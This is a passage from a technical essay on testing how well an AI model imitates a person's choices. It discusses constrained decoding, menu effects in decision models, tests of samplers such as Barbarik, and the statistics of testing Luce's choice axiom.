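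*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that this kind of masking can distort a language model's distribution. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The rule allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so conditional sampling gives each allowed string a probability of 1/17. But masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of all strings start with 0 and 00000 is the only one of those allowed.

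To get M_S, the model has to take account of what lies ahead. Let h(y) be the probability that the model, having written y, would finish with an allowed text if left alone. If p(v | y) is the usual probability of writing token v after y, *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the correct probability as

p(v | y) × h(yv)/h(y).

In the example, h is 0.05 after "Yes", 0.9 after "No" and 0.39 before the first word. The probability that the model starts with "Yes" should therefore be 0.6 × 0.05/0.39, or about 8 percent.

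Calculating h is usually impossible because it requires adding up the probabilities of every allowed continuation. The simplest alternative is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards everything outside S. According to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), the computation needed for each sample is proportional to 1/M(S). The time spent waiting for a person to do something rare grows by the same factor.

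Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, reduce the waste while keeping the sampling exact. Each time the model generates an output, their algorithm records all the forbidden continuations that branch off from it and subtracts their probability from later draws. In tests that generated input files for software, the algorithm was rejecting 70 to 95 percent of outputs after 100 samples. In some of these tests, an older method that records only the failures it has seen still rejected more than 99 percent after 1,000 samples.

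Approximate methods are faster. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate h from 1,000 unrestricted outputs. On average, this reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from M_S to between a fifth and a quarter of its value under plain masking, and it took at most 1.25 times as long. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses a Markov chain whose distribution gets steadily closer to M_S as it runs. Parys and colleagues object that methods of this type give no principled rule for when to stop, and that early samples can be badly biased. This matters more than speed for a tester, who would attribute any sampling error to the imitator.

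The tester doesn't need any of these methods for menus short enough for a person to read. The model can calculate the probability of each allowed text, token by token, and the tester can then rescale the probabilities, as in the table's third column. This gives M_S without sampling error, provided the model's owner reveals the token probabilities. Some subcube queries are also easy. If the tester fixes the first three words of a message and leaves the fourth open, the model can continue from those three words. Fixing the last word and leaving the earlier ones open is harder, because the model must then take the last word into account when choosing the earlier ones.

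Step-by-step masking can resemble a person's response to a restriction, since someone limited to two set replies would also accept 60 percent of invitations, regardless of how the replies were worded. But this depends on word order. If the two allowed messages differed only in their last word, masking would give M_S exactly, while the person would still accept 60 percent of invitations.

### Listing the options in the prompt

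A tester can also restrict a language model the way one restricts a person, by listing the options and asking it to choose. L_S denotes the distribution of its answers. Because a language model computes its probabilities from everything in the prompt, the list adds information as well as restricting the choice, so L_S need not equal M_S.

The most detailed measurements come from decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option without generating text. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and tested one such model, Jev, with 299,463 calls. Jev classified bank customers' messages, requests to a digital assistant and news stories. It is designed to give the right answer, not to imitate people, so the study shows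 how the list of options can change a model's probabilities but not whether people's choices change in the same way.

For each text, Rajput and colleagues took the correct label and the wrong label Jev rated most plausible. They asked Jev to choose between the two, then added a third option and measured how much the log-odds between the first two changed. The third option was an unrelated topic, a random label from the same set, a label similar to one of the two, or a paraphrase of the wrong one. Identical calls to Jev give slightly different answers, so they repeated the calls and subtracted the random variation. They also balanced the order of the two original labels. The main results cover the 573 customer messages and assistant requests for which both labels had a probability of at least 0.05.

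Every kind of added option shifted the odds between the original two options, typically by 0.20 to 0.52 nats. Even unrelated topics shifted them by 0.20 to 0.23 nats, although they received at most 0.1 percent of the probability. When an added option receives so little probability, a shift of that size generally means that one of the original two became more likely, which violates regularity.

The paraphrase was the most informative option. The right answer's average probability was 0.656 with the original pair and fell to 0.640 when the paraphrase was added. Luce's axiom predicts a fall to 0.49, and elimination by aspects predicts no change. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the probability that went to the two wordings, whereas elimination by aspects predicts half.

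Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on two other systems. Kev-4B scores each option separately, then rescales the scores. They prompted the other system, the language model Qwen3.5-4B-Base, with a list of the options and read off the probability of each option's name. The table gives the results in nats.

| System or theory | Typical shift from one added option | Paraphrase added: right answer against the original wording | Paraphrase added: right answer against both wordings together |
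|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's axiom | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Elimination by aspects | depends on the option | +0.69 | 0 |
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | +0.01 | −0.56 |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | −0.01 | −0.43 |

Kev-4B comes close to satisfying the axiom because its design mostly keeps the options from affecting one another. The Qwen model has the largest shifts, but they go in both directions and cancel out, so its average shift against the original wording is almost zero. A tester who looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that it obeyed the axiom.

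Longer lists produced larger shifts. With unrelated options as padding, the typical shift relative to the original pair was 0.26 nats with 4 options on the list, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. With mostly related options, it reached 0.80. A shift of 1 nat changes a probability of 0.70 to either 0.46 or 0.86. A tester who cut a list of 255 options down to a pair would make the same change in reverse. The shift was still growing at 255 options, but it is unknown how it would change with the much larger number of messages a person could write.

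Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the effect, with shifts below 0.02 nats. But picking the option with the highest probability of "yes" gave the correct answer 8.7 percentage points less often than having Jev choose from a list. Comparing the options evidently helps a model find the right answer, so developers have a reason to build models that violate the axiom.

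Near-duplicates give them another reason. In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) added paraphrases of wrong answers to the menus of several decision models. When a customer asked about credit card fees, a model called Laya gave the correct label a probability of 0.91. This fell to 0.17 after they added five paraphrases of a label about finding cash machines. Part of the problem is Luce's formula, which gives every paraphrase its own share of the probability. Their remedy divides each option's weight by roughly the number of near-copies it has on the menu. In a model that scored options separately, this raised accuracy with five paraphrases from 57 to 74 percent. The corrected model treats paraphrases more as a person would, but when a menu includes only some of a group of near-copies, its choices no longer match its conditional samples.

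### Removing an option

In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) gave three decision models (Jev, Liquid d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions) lists with several correct options, such as the two passages needed to answer a question. Munot then removed the most probable correct option and compared the next correct option's new probability with the value that rescaling predicts.

Across three models and three datasets, the average probabilities differed from rescaling's predictions by 0.01 to 0.13. The difference was largest for Jev on questions about Wikipedia-style passages, where rescaling predicted 0.80 and Jev gave 0.67, a shift of about 0.7 nats. Jev and Liquid d1 always gave the remaining option less probability than rescaling predicted, while GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave it more on two of the datasets. These are differences between averages, so they may understate the shifts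 on individual lists, as the average did for the Qwen model.

Li and Chen (2026), in *JevCascade*, report a seemingly more encouraging result. They took the probabilities that decision models gave to a full list of options, kept only those for a smaller menu, and used the most probable remaining option to predict how often each model would answer correctly if shown only that menu. Across six families of decision models, the predictions were usually within 4.2 percentage points of the actual rate. Errors were larger when a model's own first answers determined the menu. For one model, they reached 9.8 points with two options and 14.2 with three.

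Predicting a model's accuracy is much easier than predicting its probabilities. If rescaling gives the leading option a probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.6, rescaling still predicts the model's top choice correctly, although the log-odds have shifted by 1.8 nats. Errors on different questions can also cancel out in the overall accuracy. Li and Chen's results are therefore useful for estimating how well a model will classify messages when it chooses from a shorter list, but they are weak evidence about whether L_S equals M_S.

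Li and Chen also used the average rescaled probability of the correct answer to predict accuracy, and were off by 21.0 points. That error reflects how well the probabilities match the frequency of correct answers as well as any menu effect, so it does not show that rescaling fails by that much. For example, a model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and always picks it has an accuracy of 100 percent and an average probability of 60 percent, whether or not it obeys the axiom.

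*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) compares the probabilities directly. Feng added an irrelevant option to a list, removed an option, or asked about two options alone, and checked whether the total variation distance between the new probabilities and the rescaled old ones was at most 0.05. On average, 21 openly available decision models passed 75.5 percent of these tests. Three models passed all of them, and the worst passed a third. A model that ignored the text and gave every option the same probability would also pass them all, so a perfect score shows that the tester can restrict a model by listing options, but not that the model is a good imitator.

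### Whether models share people's menu effects

In one respect, Jev departed from the axiom in the same way as people. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from the wrong answer, much as a second bus takes riders mainly from the first. This moved the odds by 0.10 nats in favor of the right answer. Rajput and colleagues found no attraction effect, but they did not test dominated decoys. Jev's typical shifts are about as large as the 0.4 nats common in decoy experiments on people, but this could be a coincidence because the tasks and the added options were so different.

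Most research comparing language models with people varies the circumstances of a choice and keeps the options fixed. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 language models to choose between a standard and a premium version of 100 products. Some prompts framed the purchase as a treat and others as routine. As consumer research would predict, every model chose the premium version more often when the prompt framed the purchase as a treat, on average more than twice as often.

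Sun and colleagues then made small changes to prices and quality to measure how ten of the models weighed them. The theory they were testing predicts that a person in an indulgent setting cares less about price and more about quality. Both shifts appeared in 26 percent of the combinations of model and prompt, and 12 percent showed the opposite of both. A model can therefore react to a setting in the same direction as people while weighing price and quality differently, so its choices may diverge from theirs when prices change.

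Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, compared the size of such effects in models and people. They had 17 models shop online by choosing between two products, and gave 30 people the same 50 pairs. Among people, seeing a product first changed the probability of choosing it by about 4 percentage points, a higher rating changed it by 5, a lower price by 9.4, and a message such as "best seller" by 9.9. The effects on the models were often three to ten times as large, and some exceeded 90 points.

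Part of this difference may come from a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Cherep and colleagues set it to 0.1 where they could. This multiplies the log-odds between possible next tokens by ten, so a slight preference for one product can become near certainty. At a temperature of 1, the same models might choose more like people, although they might still react too strongly. An imitator has to reproduce how variable people's choices are, so a tester should run it at the temperature at which it will be used.

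A model may also reproduce an effect because its training data or prompt describes the effect. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. The models' choices were more loss averse when the summary reported stronger loss aversion, even though the summaries described it as a bias. The summaries were in the prompt, but reports of decoy experiments in the training data might have a similar influence. If so, a model could show the decoy effect in questions that look like textbook examples but not in ordinary decisions with the same structure.

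None of these experiments gave people and models the same long and short menus, so they don't show whether the menu effects match. Rajput and colleagues list such a comparison among their next steps.

### Two comparisons

A tester who has collected restricted choices from people can compare them with either L_S or M_S. Comparing R_S with L_S tests whether the model copies people's reactions to menus, because the person and the model choose from the same list. This is the right test for a model that will stand in for people in surveys or on shopping sites, where people choose from lists. People and the model should then get the same wording, order of options and chance to refuse. Order can matter a great deal. When Munot listed five identical copies of a correct option, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions picked the first copy in 76 to 98 percent of their answers.

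The tests in the theory of conditional sampling call for M_S, but on the human side they call for D_S, which the tester doesn't have. Using R_S in its place combines two differences:

R_S(x) − M_S(x) = [R_S(x) − D_S(x)] + [D_S(x) − M_S(x)].

The first bracket is the effect of restricting the person, and the second is the imitator's error. The two may add up or cancel out, so the total doesn't show how large either one is. A test meant to detect a small imitator error can tolerate only a small restriction effect.

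The employee's choices, where D_S is 0.26 and R_S is 0.83, show how misleading both comparisons can be. For each of three imitators, the table gives the probability of a backup under M_S and L_S and the size of each difference.

| Imitator | M_S | L_S | R_S against L_S | R_S against M_S | True error, D_S against M_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies ordinary behavior and reactions to menus | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
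| Copies ordinary behavior but has no menu effects | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Makes backups far too often | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

Only one imitator passes both comparisons, and it is also the only one that gets the employee's ordinary behavior wrong. Someone using it to predict how many deleted files could be recovered would expect 83 percent of them to have backups, but only 26 percent do.

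## What the mismatch does to a test of an imitator

A full test combines many comparisons between restricted choices and an imitator's conditional samples into one verdict. How much menu effects distort that verdict depends on the test's design. The most practical designs come from work on samplers, programs that pick a random solution to a set of constraints. Software testers use them to choose which configurations of a program to try. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of JHipster, a web development tool with 45 optional features and more than 26,000 valid configurations. Fast samplers often favor some solutions, and this bias is hard to notice when a problem has far more solutions than anyone could sample.

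### A test that compares pairs

In Chakraborty and Meel, in *On Testing of Uniform Samplers*, the test is called Barbarik, and it checks whether a sampler picks every solution equally often. Barbarik2, from Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020), in *On Testing of Samplers*, handles unequal target probabilities too. It uses a slow but accurate reference sampler and works in rounds:

1. Draw one solution, x, from the sampler under test and another, y, from the reference. If they are the same, go to the next round.
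2. Calculate the correct odds of x to y from the target probabilities.
3. Write a new problem that allows only x and y, and run the sampler under test on it many times.
4. Reject the sampler if it returns x too often. Otherwise start another round, and accept the sampler if it passes them all.

Drawing one solution from the sampler and the other from the reference makes an error easier to find, because a faulty sampler's output tends to contain solutions it produces too often, and the reference tends to contain some it produces too rarely.

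Meel and colleagues used 14 rounds in their experiments. For two solutions that should be equally likely, their settings call for about 6,200 runs per pair, and the test rejects the sampler if x makes up more than 57.9 percent of the results. Rejection therefore requires the sampler's odds to be about 1.37 times the correct odds, a shift of 0.32 nats. The threshold is nearly the same when one solution should be much more likely than the other. However, these settings guarantee a high chance of rejection only for samplers whose total variation distance from the target is at least 0.8.

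The third step relies on what Meel and colleagues call subquery consistency, the assumption that a sampler run on the restricted problem returns independent draws from its original distribution, conditioned on the pair. This is the equation R_S = D_S applied to a program instead of a person.

Barbarik2 can accept good samplers without the assumption, because its definition of a good sampler requires nearly correct probabilities on every problem, including the restricted ones. But it needs the assumption to reject bad samplers. Suppose a sampler returns x three times as often as y on the original problem, when the two should be equally likely, but returns them equally often when they are the only solutions. Barbarik2 would not detect the error by testing this pair.

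Barbarik2 disguises the restriction to make it harder for a sampler to pass by sampling correctly only during a test. It adds 12 dummy variables, which give x and y 4,095 versions each, and ties them to a randomly chosen part of the original problem.

Meel and colleagues state that it is "not known how to test" whether a sampler is subquery consistent. They cite Barbarik2's results on 72 problems as weak evidence that common samplers are. Barbarik2 rejected two samplers that lack theoretical guarantees, one on 68 problems and the other on 62, and accepted a sampler that has such guarantees on all 35 problems that sampler could handle. One would hope for these verdicts, but a sampler could behave badly on a restricted problem and well on the original, so a rejection doesn't show that the two behaviors match.

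### Later tests of samplers

In the worst case, the number of samples Barbarik2 needs grows with the square of the largest ratio between two target probabilities, and for one problem it reached 6 × 10²⁷. Pote and Meel (2022), in *On Scalable Testing of Samplers*, reduced this number by comparing only solutions whose target probabilities are within a factor of two of each other. Their version, Barbarik3, needed about 10 times fewer samples for one sampler and 450 times fewer for another. But they still restrict the sampler to pairs in the same way and assume that the results are conditional samples.

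*Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) relies on a different assumption. Its method uses subcube queries, which fix the first few parts of a solution. The sampler must be self-reducible, meaning that for any fixed beginning there is a smaller problem on which the sampler behaves as it does on the original problem, conditioned on that beginning. This requirement is narrower than subquery consistency because it covers only one kind of restriction, but it still assumes that restricted behavior matches conditional behavior.

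Language models meet the requirement by design, because they compute the next token from the text so far, whoever wrote it. People may not meet it, as the replies that had to start with "Unfortunately" showed. Later work has therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one for some samplers, but offers no general way to check it.

CMSGen shows how a flawed sampler can pass Barbarik. Its developers used Barbarik to adjust the settings of an existing program until the output looked uniform enough. *On Quantitative Testing of Samplers* (Soos, Golia and colleagues, 2022) then introduced a stricter test, which CMSGen did not pass. Zeyen and colleagues applied five statistical tests that use only samples from the original problems, so they need no assumption about restricted ones. One checks whether each variable is true in the right share of solutions. CMSGen failed all five tests, and SPUR,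 which Barbarik had used as its reference sampler, failed four.

Subquery inconsistency could explain why Barbarik accepted CMSGen, but so could lenient settings. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested a program built on CMSGen that puts items in a random order. In the 13 cases they tabulate, its estimated distance from uniform was between 0.11 and 0.18. A test designed to detect only very large errors could miss errors of this size even if its assumption of subquery consistency held.

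### A perfect imitator that fails

In a test of an imitator, the tester can calculate M_S exactly for a short menu, so only the person, who serves as the reference, has to choose from the restricted menu. In each round, the tester draws an action x from the imitator and an action y from the record of the person's ordinary behavior. The tester calculates the imitator's odds of x to y and asks the person to choose between the two many times. With Barbarik2's threshold, the imitator fails if its odds are more than 1.37 times the person's.

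Let e be the imitator's error, the amount by which its log-odds of x to y exceed those under D_S. Let b be the menu effect, the amount by which the person's restricted log-odds exceed those under D_S. The imitator's log-odds then exceed the person's restricted log-odds by e − b, and the tester rejects when e − b is above 0.32 nats.

For a perfect imitator, e is zero, so any rejection comes from b or from chance. Both actions are drawn from the same distribution D, so a menu effect on the pair is as likely to disfavor x as to favor it. Suppose every pair has a menu effect of 0.41 nats, about the size of a typical decoy effect. Half of all rounds will then end in rejection, and the perfect imitator will pass 14 rounds about once in 16,000 tests.

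If one pair in five has an effect of this size and the others have none, each round rejects the perfect imitator with probability 0.1. Over 14 rounds, the imitator fails 77 percent of the time, although Meel and colleagues chose settings that should keep this figure below 20 percent. A single rejection is enough to fail the imitator, so the test can be unreliable even when menu effects are small on average.

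### A flawed imitator that passes

An imitator with errors passes if e is close to b on the pairs that come up, and training can produce this closeness.

The person who accepts 60 percent of invitations has 100 equally common ways of accepting and 4 of refusing. Offered one acceptance and one refusal, they choose the acceptance 60 percent of the time. Offered two acceptances or two refusals, they choose each half the time. If a developer trains an imitator on these answers using Luce's formula, it gives each acceptance a weight of 0.6 and each refusal a weight of 0.4, which fits every pair perfectly. But the acceptances have a total weight of 60 and the refusals only 1.6, so when the imitator writes freely, it accepts 97 percent of invitations.

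This imitator would pass any number of pair queries, even though its total variation distance from the person is 0.37. An imitator that copied the person's ordinary messages exactly would fail in the first round where x was a refusal and y an acceptance, because its odds of sending that refusal would be 25 times the person's. A developer who kept adjusting an imitator until it passed this test, as CMSGen's developers did with Barbarik, would be pushing it toward the wrong behavior.

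### How large a difference proves an error

Suppose the tester knows from other evidence that restricted choices are never further than some distance τ from conditional samples, so that d(R_S, D_S) ≤ τ. By the triangle inequality,

d(R_S, M_S) − τ ≤ d(D_S, M_S) ≤ d(R_S, M_S) + τ.

The middle term is the imitator's true error on the menu. Let τ be 0.10, which allows an even split to become 60:40. If the person's answers differ from the imitator's probabilities by 0.07, the true error could be anything from 0 to 0.17. If they differ by 0.15, the true error is at least 0.05. Only a difference above τ proves that the imitator is wrong, and even if the two agree perfectly, the true error could be as large as τ.

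A tester who rejects whenever the difference exceeds τ will never reject a perfect imitator, apart from random error. But this rule can miss errors as large as 2τ, because a menu effect can cancel up to τ of the imitator's error.

Collecting more answers reduces random error but does not change τ. The table shows this for a pair of options that the person chooses about equally often, with τ at 10 percentage points.

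| Answers per pair | Margin of random error (95%) | Observed difference needed to prove an error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 19.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 13.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 11.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 10.1 points |

If a tester ignores τ, more data makes a perfect imitator more likely to fail. Suppose a menu effect turns an even split into 60:40, and the tester runs an ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level. The imitator then fails about half the time with 100 answers and almost always with 1,000.

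One remedy might be a tolerant test, which must accept when the distance between two distributions is below one limit and reject when it is above a second, higher limit. Kumar, Meel and Pote (2023), in *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning*, designed such a test because most applications only need the two distributions to be close. But the limits apply to the distance between the full distributions, whereas τ applies to a single menu. A method that multiplies results from many menus can turn a small τ into a large error.

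### Errors that multiply

Such methods are attractive because direct comparisons with rare actions require so many answers. If one action has probability 0.1 and another has probability 10⁻⁶, conditional sampling from the pair yields the rare one about once in 100,000 answers. The tester could instead find four intermediate actions, with probabilities 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, and compare each action with the next. About 1,200 answers per comparison give each tenfold ratio a standard error of 10 percent. The five comparisons take 6,000 answers in total and give the overall ratio a standard error of about 22 percent. A direct comparison would need 2 million answers for the same precision.

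Menu effects multiply along the same chain. If each comparison shifts the odds toward the rarer action by a factor of 1.5, enough to turn 50:50 into 60:40, the final estimate is too high by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. This is far more than the random error of 22 percent.

Shifts in random directions partly cancel. Of the 32 equally likely combinations of direction, 20 leave the estimate off by a factor of 1.5, 10 by a factor of 3.4, and only 2 by the full factor of 7.6. In log-odds, k equal shifts total k times the size of one if they are all in the same direction, but typically about √k times if their directions are independent.

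| Comparisons in the chain | All shifts in the same direction | Typical result with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 7.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 58 times | 3.6 times |
| 20 | 3,300 times | 6.1 times |

The middle column is a concern because a chain runs from common actions to rare ones, so anything that favors the rarer of two options biases every step in the same direction. Suppose people pick at random on one query in ten, perhaps because their attention lapses. Odds of 10 to 1 at each step become 6.6 to 1, and after five steps the estimate for the rare action is about eight times too high. If choosing between two options instead makes people more consistent than they are in daily life, every step favors the more common option and the estimate is too low.

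Breaking up the comparison can still be better than making it directly. Someone who picks at random on one query in ten would choose the one-in-a-million action in 5 percent of direct comparisons with the common one. The tester would then overestimate the rare action's probability by a factor of more than 5,000.

The theory of conditional sampling also uses long chains, but the only error in it is random. Bhattacharyya and colleagues multiply n conditional probabilities to find the probability of one solution. To keep the total relative error below γ, they allow each factor an error of γ/√n, which is 2.2 percent per word for a 20-word message and a total error of 10 percent. Kumar and colleagues also rely on random errors at different steps being independent. A menu effect that worked in the same direction at every word would have to stay below about 0.5 percent per word for the same total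 error, and repeating the questions would not reduce it.

These chains go through nested sets, such as all messages that begin with "I", then all that begin with "I can't". Adar points out that pairs alone don't fit this scheme. A chain of pairs gives only relative odds, so it must start from an action whose probability the tester already knows.

An error in the estimated probabilities carries over to the estimated distance between the person and the imitator. Kumar and colleagues use a formula that, for an imitator, reads

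d(D, M) = average of max(0, 1 − D(x)/M(x)),

where the average is over actions x drawn from M. For a perfect imitator every term is zero. But suppose the tester estimates each D(x) through five steps, each off by a factor of 1.5. With random directions, the perfect imitator's estimated distance is 0.24. If every step makes the estimate of D(x) too low, it is 0.87.

If every step makes the estimate too high, a perfect imitator correctly scores zero, but some very bad imitators also score zero. Suppose half of an imitator's output consists of messages that it produces seven times as often as the person does. Its true distance from the person is at least 0.43. But the tester's estimates of D(x) are 7.6 times too high, so the person seems to produce these messages more often than the imitator does, and they add nothing to the estimated distance.

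### One action against many

Falahatgar, Jafarpour and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling*, balance a menu differently, by comparing one action with a set of less likely ones whose combined probability is about the same. When one of the two distributions is already known, as an imitator's may be, their test needs only about 1/ε² conditional samples, however many actions there are.

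A balanced set can reduce the damage from near-duplicates. In the invitation example, each refusal has probability 0.1 and each acceptance 0.006, so one refusal is about as likely as 17 acceptances together. Conditioning on these 18 messages gives the refusal a probability of 49.5 percent. The person, who cares only about whether to go, refuses 40 percent of the time. The shift is 0.39 nats, compared with 3.2 nats when the menu has one message of each kind.

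Balancing a likely message with many less likely ones makes the menu longer, which brings back the problems of limited attention and choice overload. The menu can even become too long to read. If each of the less likely messages had probability 10⁻⁹, it would take 100 million of them to balance one message with probability 0.1.

Chains are the most vulnerable to small menu effects that point the same way, because they multiply those effects. Tests that reject after a single bad pair are more vulnerable to occasional large effects. Large sets can avoid some of the distortion found in pairs, but only if people can consider the whole menu and the set isn't skewed toward similar options.

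### When both sides are language models

Long chains can work well when nobody doubts the conditional probabilities. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) estimate the distance between two models that write text one token at a time, for example to check whether two companies that claim to offer the same model really do.

The method assumes that a tester can give either model any beginning of a text and receive a sampled next token or all the next-token probabilities. For a text of n tokens, with at most K possible tokens at each step, the number of queries grows as n²K/ε² with samples and as n/ε² with exact probabilities. For n = 20, K = 20 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 800,000 and 2,000 queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

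A model's reported probabilities vary slightly from one query to the next, for instance because the computer is handling other requests at the same time. Price and colleagues allow for this noise by averaging repeated queries. They assume that the noise is independent from query to query, and they treat the average as the model's true probability by definition.

In their experiments, they ran models with different software routines for the same internal calculation. When two setups in fact used the same routine, the estimated distance between them kept falling with more repetitions, toward the level that noise alone would produce. When the routines differed, the estimate settled above zero. A comparison between a person's restricted choices and a perfect imitator could also settle above zero, because the person's answers average out to R_S, while the imitator's probabilities match D_S.

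People also can't list their exact next-word probabilities, so a tester would have to rely on samples. For twenty-word messages and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the formula for samples gives 40 million queries, each of which gives someone the beginning of a message and asks for the next word. The answers would be conditional samples only if people continued a stranger's opening as they would have if they had written it themselves. Someone given the first half of an angry message may well finish it more calmly than a person who was angry enough to write it.

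## Measuring the gap and asking in ways that narrow it

A tester who knew how far restricted choices differ from conditional samples could allow for the difference, as in the calculations with the limit τ. Measuring that difference means testing whether R_S = D_S or, more broadly, whether Luce's choice axiom holds. Luce considered about the smallest such test, which compares the odds of choosing one option over another from a menu of two with the same odds when a third option is added. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reports that his rough calculation called for thousands of choices.

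That figure is easy to reproduce. Suppose the options on each menu are about equally popular, and the test should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a menu effect at the 5 percent significance level. Detecting a shift of 0.41 nats, which is typical of a decoy, takes about 470 answers per menu. Detecting a shift of 0.16 nats, which moves a 50:50 split to 54:46, takes about 3,100 per menu.

### The cost of testing the axiom

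Seshadri and Ugander studied how many choices a test needs when it covers many menus. They proved that in the worst case this number grows at least as fast as √d, apart from a factor that depends on how the menus overlap. Here d is the sum of the sizes of all the menus in the test. With four options, the six pairs contribute 12 to d, the four menus of three contribute another 12, and the full menu contributes 4, so d is 28.

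| Options | d, all menus | √d, all menus | d, pairs only | √d, pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| 10 | 5,110 | 71 | 90 | 9 |
| 20 | 10 million | 3,200 | 380 | 19 |
| 50 | 3 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^8 | 2,450 | 49 |

For all menus, d roughly doubles with each new option, so the resources needed grow exponentially with the number of options. For pairs, d grows only in proportion to the number of options.

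Testing takes many choices because people can break the axiom in so many ways. Suppose someone takes a over b, b over c, and c over a, each 60 percent of the time. Each option still wins half the time, so counting wins can't distinguish this person from one who picks at random. The counts would also be the same if the preferences ran the other way around the loop. A large collection of menus contains a huge number of such loops, and each can run either way. A tester who doesn't know the directions can only look for repeated answers to the same menu, and with far fewer than √d choices, few combinations of menu and answer come up twice. Uniform distributions over long messages were hard to recognize for the same reason.

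The number of questions needed also grows with 1/δ², where δ is the total variation distance between the person's choices, over all the menus together, and the nearest choices that satisfy the axiom. If a tester divides the questions evenly among 1,000 menus and the person departs from the axiom on only one of them, δ is at most 0.001, so 1/δ² is at least a million.

Someone testing an imitator needs the axiom to hold only between unrestricted behavior and the menus in the test. Even confirming this takes many samples. Suppose the menus are N/2 pairs that together include every possible action once. The full range of N actions adds N to d, and the pairs add another N, so the number of samples needed grows at least with √(2N). That is 1.4 million for four-word messages and 1.4 × 10^30 for twenty-word messages. Conditional samples were supposed to avoid the need for so many samples, and a tester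 who first verifies the assumption everywhere loses that advantage.

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) gives a practical test for choices between pairs only, using k answers for every pair of n options. The smallest departure from Luce's formula that the test can reliably detect shrinks as 1/√(nk), so a few answers per pair are enough when there are many options. This rate matches the growth that Seshadri and Ugander found.

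Estimating the typical size of menu effects takes much less data than testing for every possible one. In the randomly generated part of their food survey, Corrêa and colleagues started with 100 menus of four foods and dropped one food at a time, which gave 500 questions with about 30 answers each. That was too few answers to learn much about any single question, so they fitted one model to all 500, in which each option's log weight moves by a random amount when the menu changes. The estimated standard deviation of these amounts was 0.21 nats, with a likely range of 0.14 to 0.29. When they fitted the model to artificial data that satisfied the axiom, the estimate was about 0.05.

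The log-odds between two options involve two such movements, so the typical shift was about √2 × 0.21, or 0.30 nats. A shift of that size turns an even split into 57:43. It suggests a τ of about 0.07 for a typical pair, or about 0.15 to cover 19 pairs in 20. But those menus lost only one option in four. Restricting someone to a rare set removes nearly everything they would have done, so the shifts may be much larger.

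### Tests that never shorten the menu

Researchers who use logit models often test IIA on data they already have. The two most common tests are by Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden (1984) and by Kenneth Small and Cheng Hsiao (1985). Statistical Horizons, which runs courses in statistics, explains them with the 1992 US presidential election. The researcher fits a logit model to everyone who voted for Bill Clinton, George H. W. Bush or Ross Perot, deletes the Perot voters, and fits the model again. If voters' characteristics now seem to affect the choice between Clinton and Bush differently, the test rejects IIA.

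An obvious objection, raised in the post, is that the remaining voters also had Perot on their ballots. Deleting his voters produces D_S, but the comparison doesn't involve R_S, because nobody in the data chose from a ballot without him. The tests can still detect that a logit model describes the data badly, but even this depends on how the researcher sets up the model. If age group is the only predictor and each group has its own parameters, deleting Perot's voters does not change the odds of Clinton against Bush within a group, so the test finds no difference, however people would have voted without Perot.

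The tests are also poor at detecting whether IIA holds. Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, ran simulations and concluded that tests of this type are "unsatisfactory for applied work". Seshadri and Ugander report that the tests often reject IIA in data generated by a model that satisfies it, even in extraordinarily large samples, and often fail to reject it in data from other models. The Hausman–McFadden statistic is sometimes negative, although in theory it follows a chi-squared distribution, which has no negative values. *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* (2011) traces this to an incorrect variance formula and offers a correction that makes the statistic behave better in small samples, but the correction doesn't provide data on choices from menus that nobody was offered.

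### Multiplying the odds around a loop

Answers from several menus can contradict Luce's formula even when no menu is part of another. Suppose a closed loop of options, in which each option shares a menu with the next and has some odds of being chosen over it on that menu. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm proved that Luce's formula fits the data if and only if these odds multiply to 1 around every such loop (leaving out any options that people never chose from a given menu).

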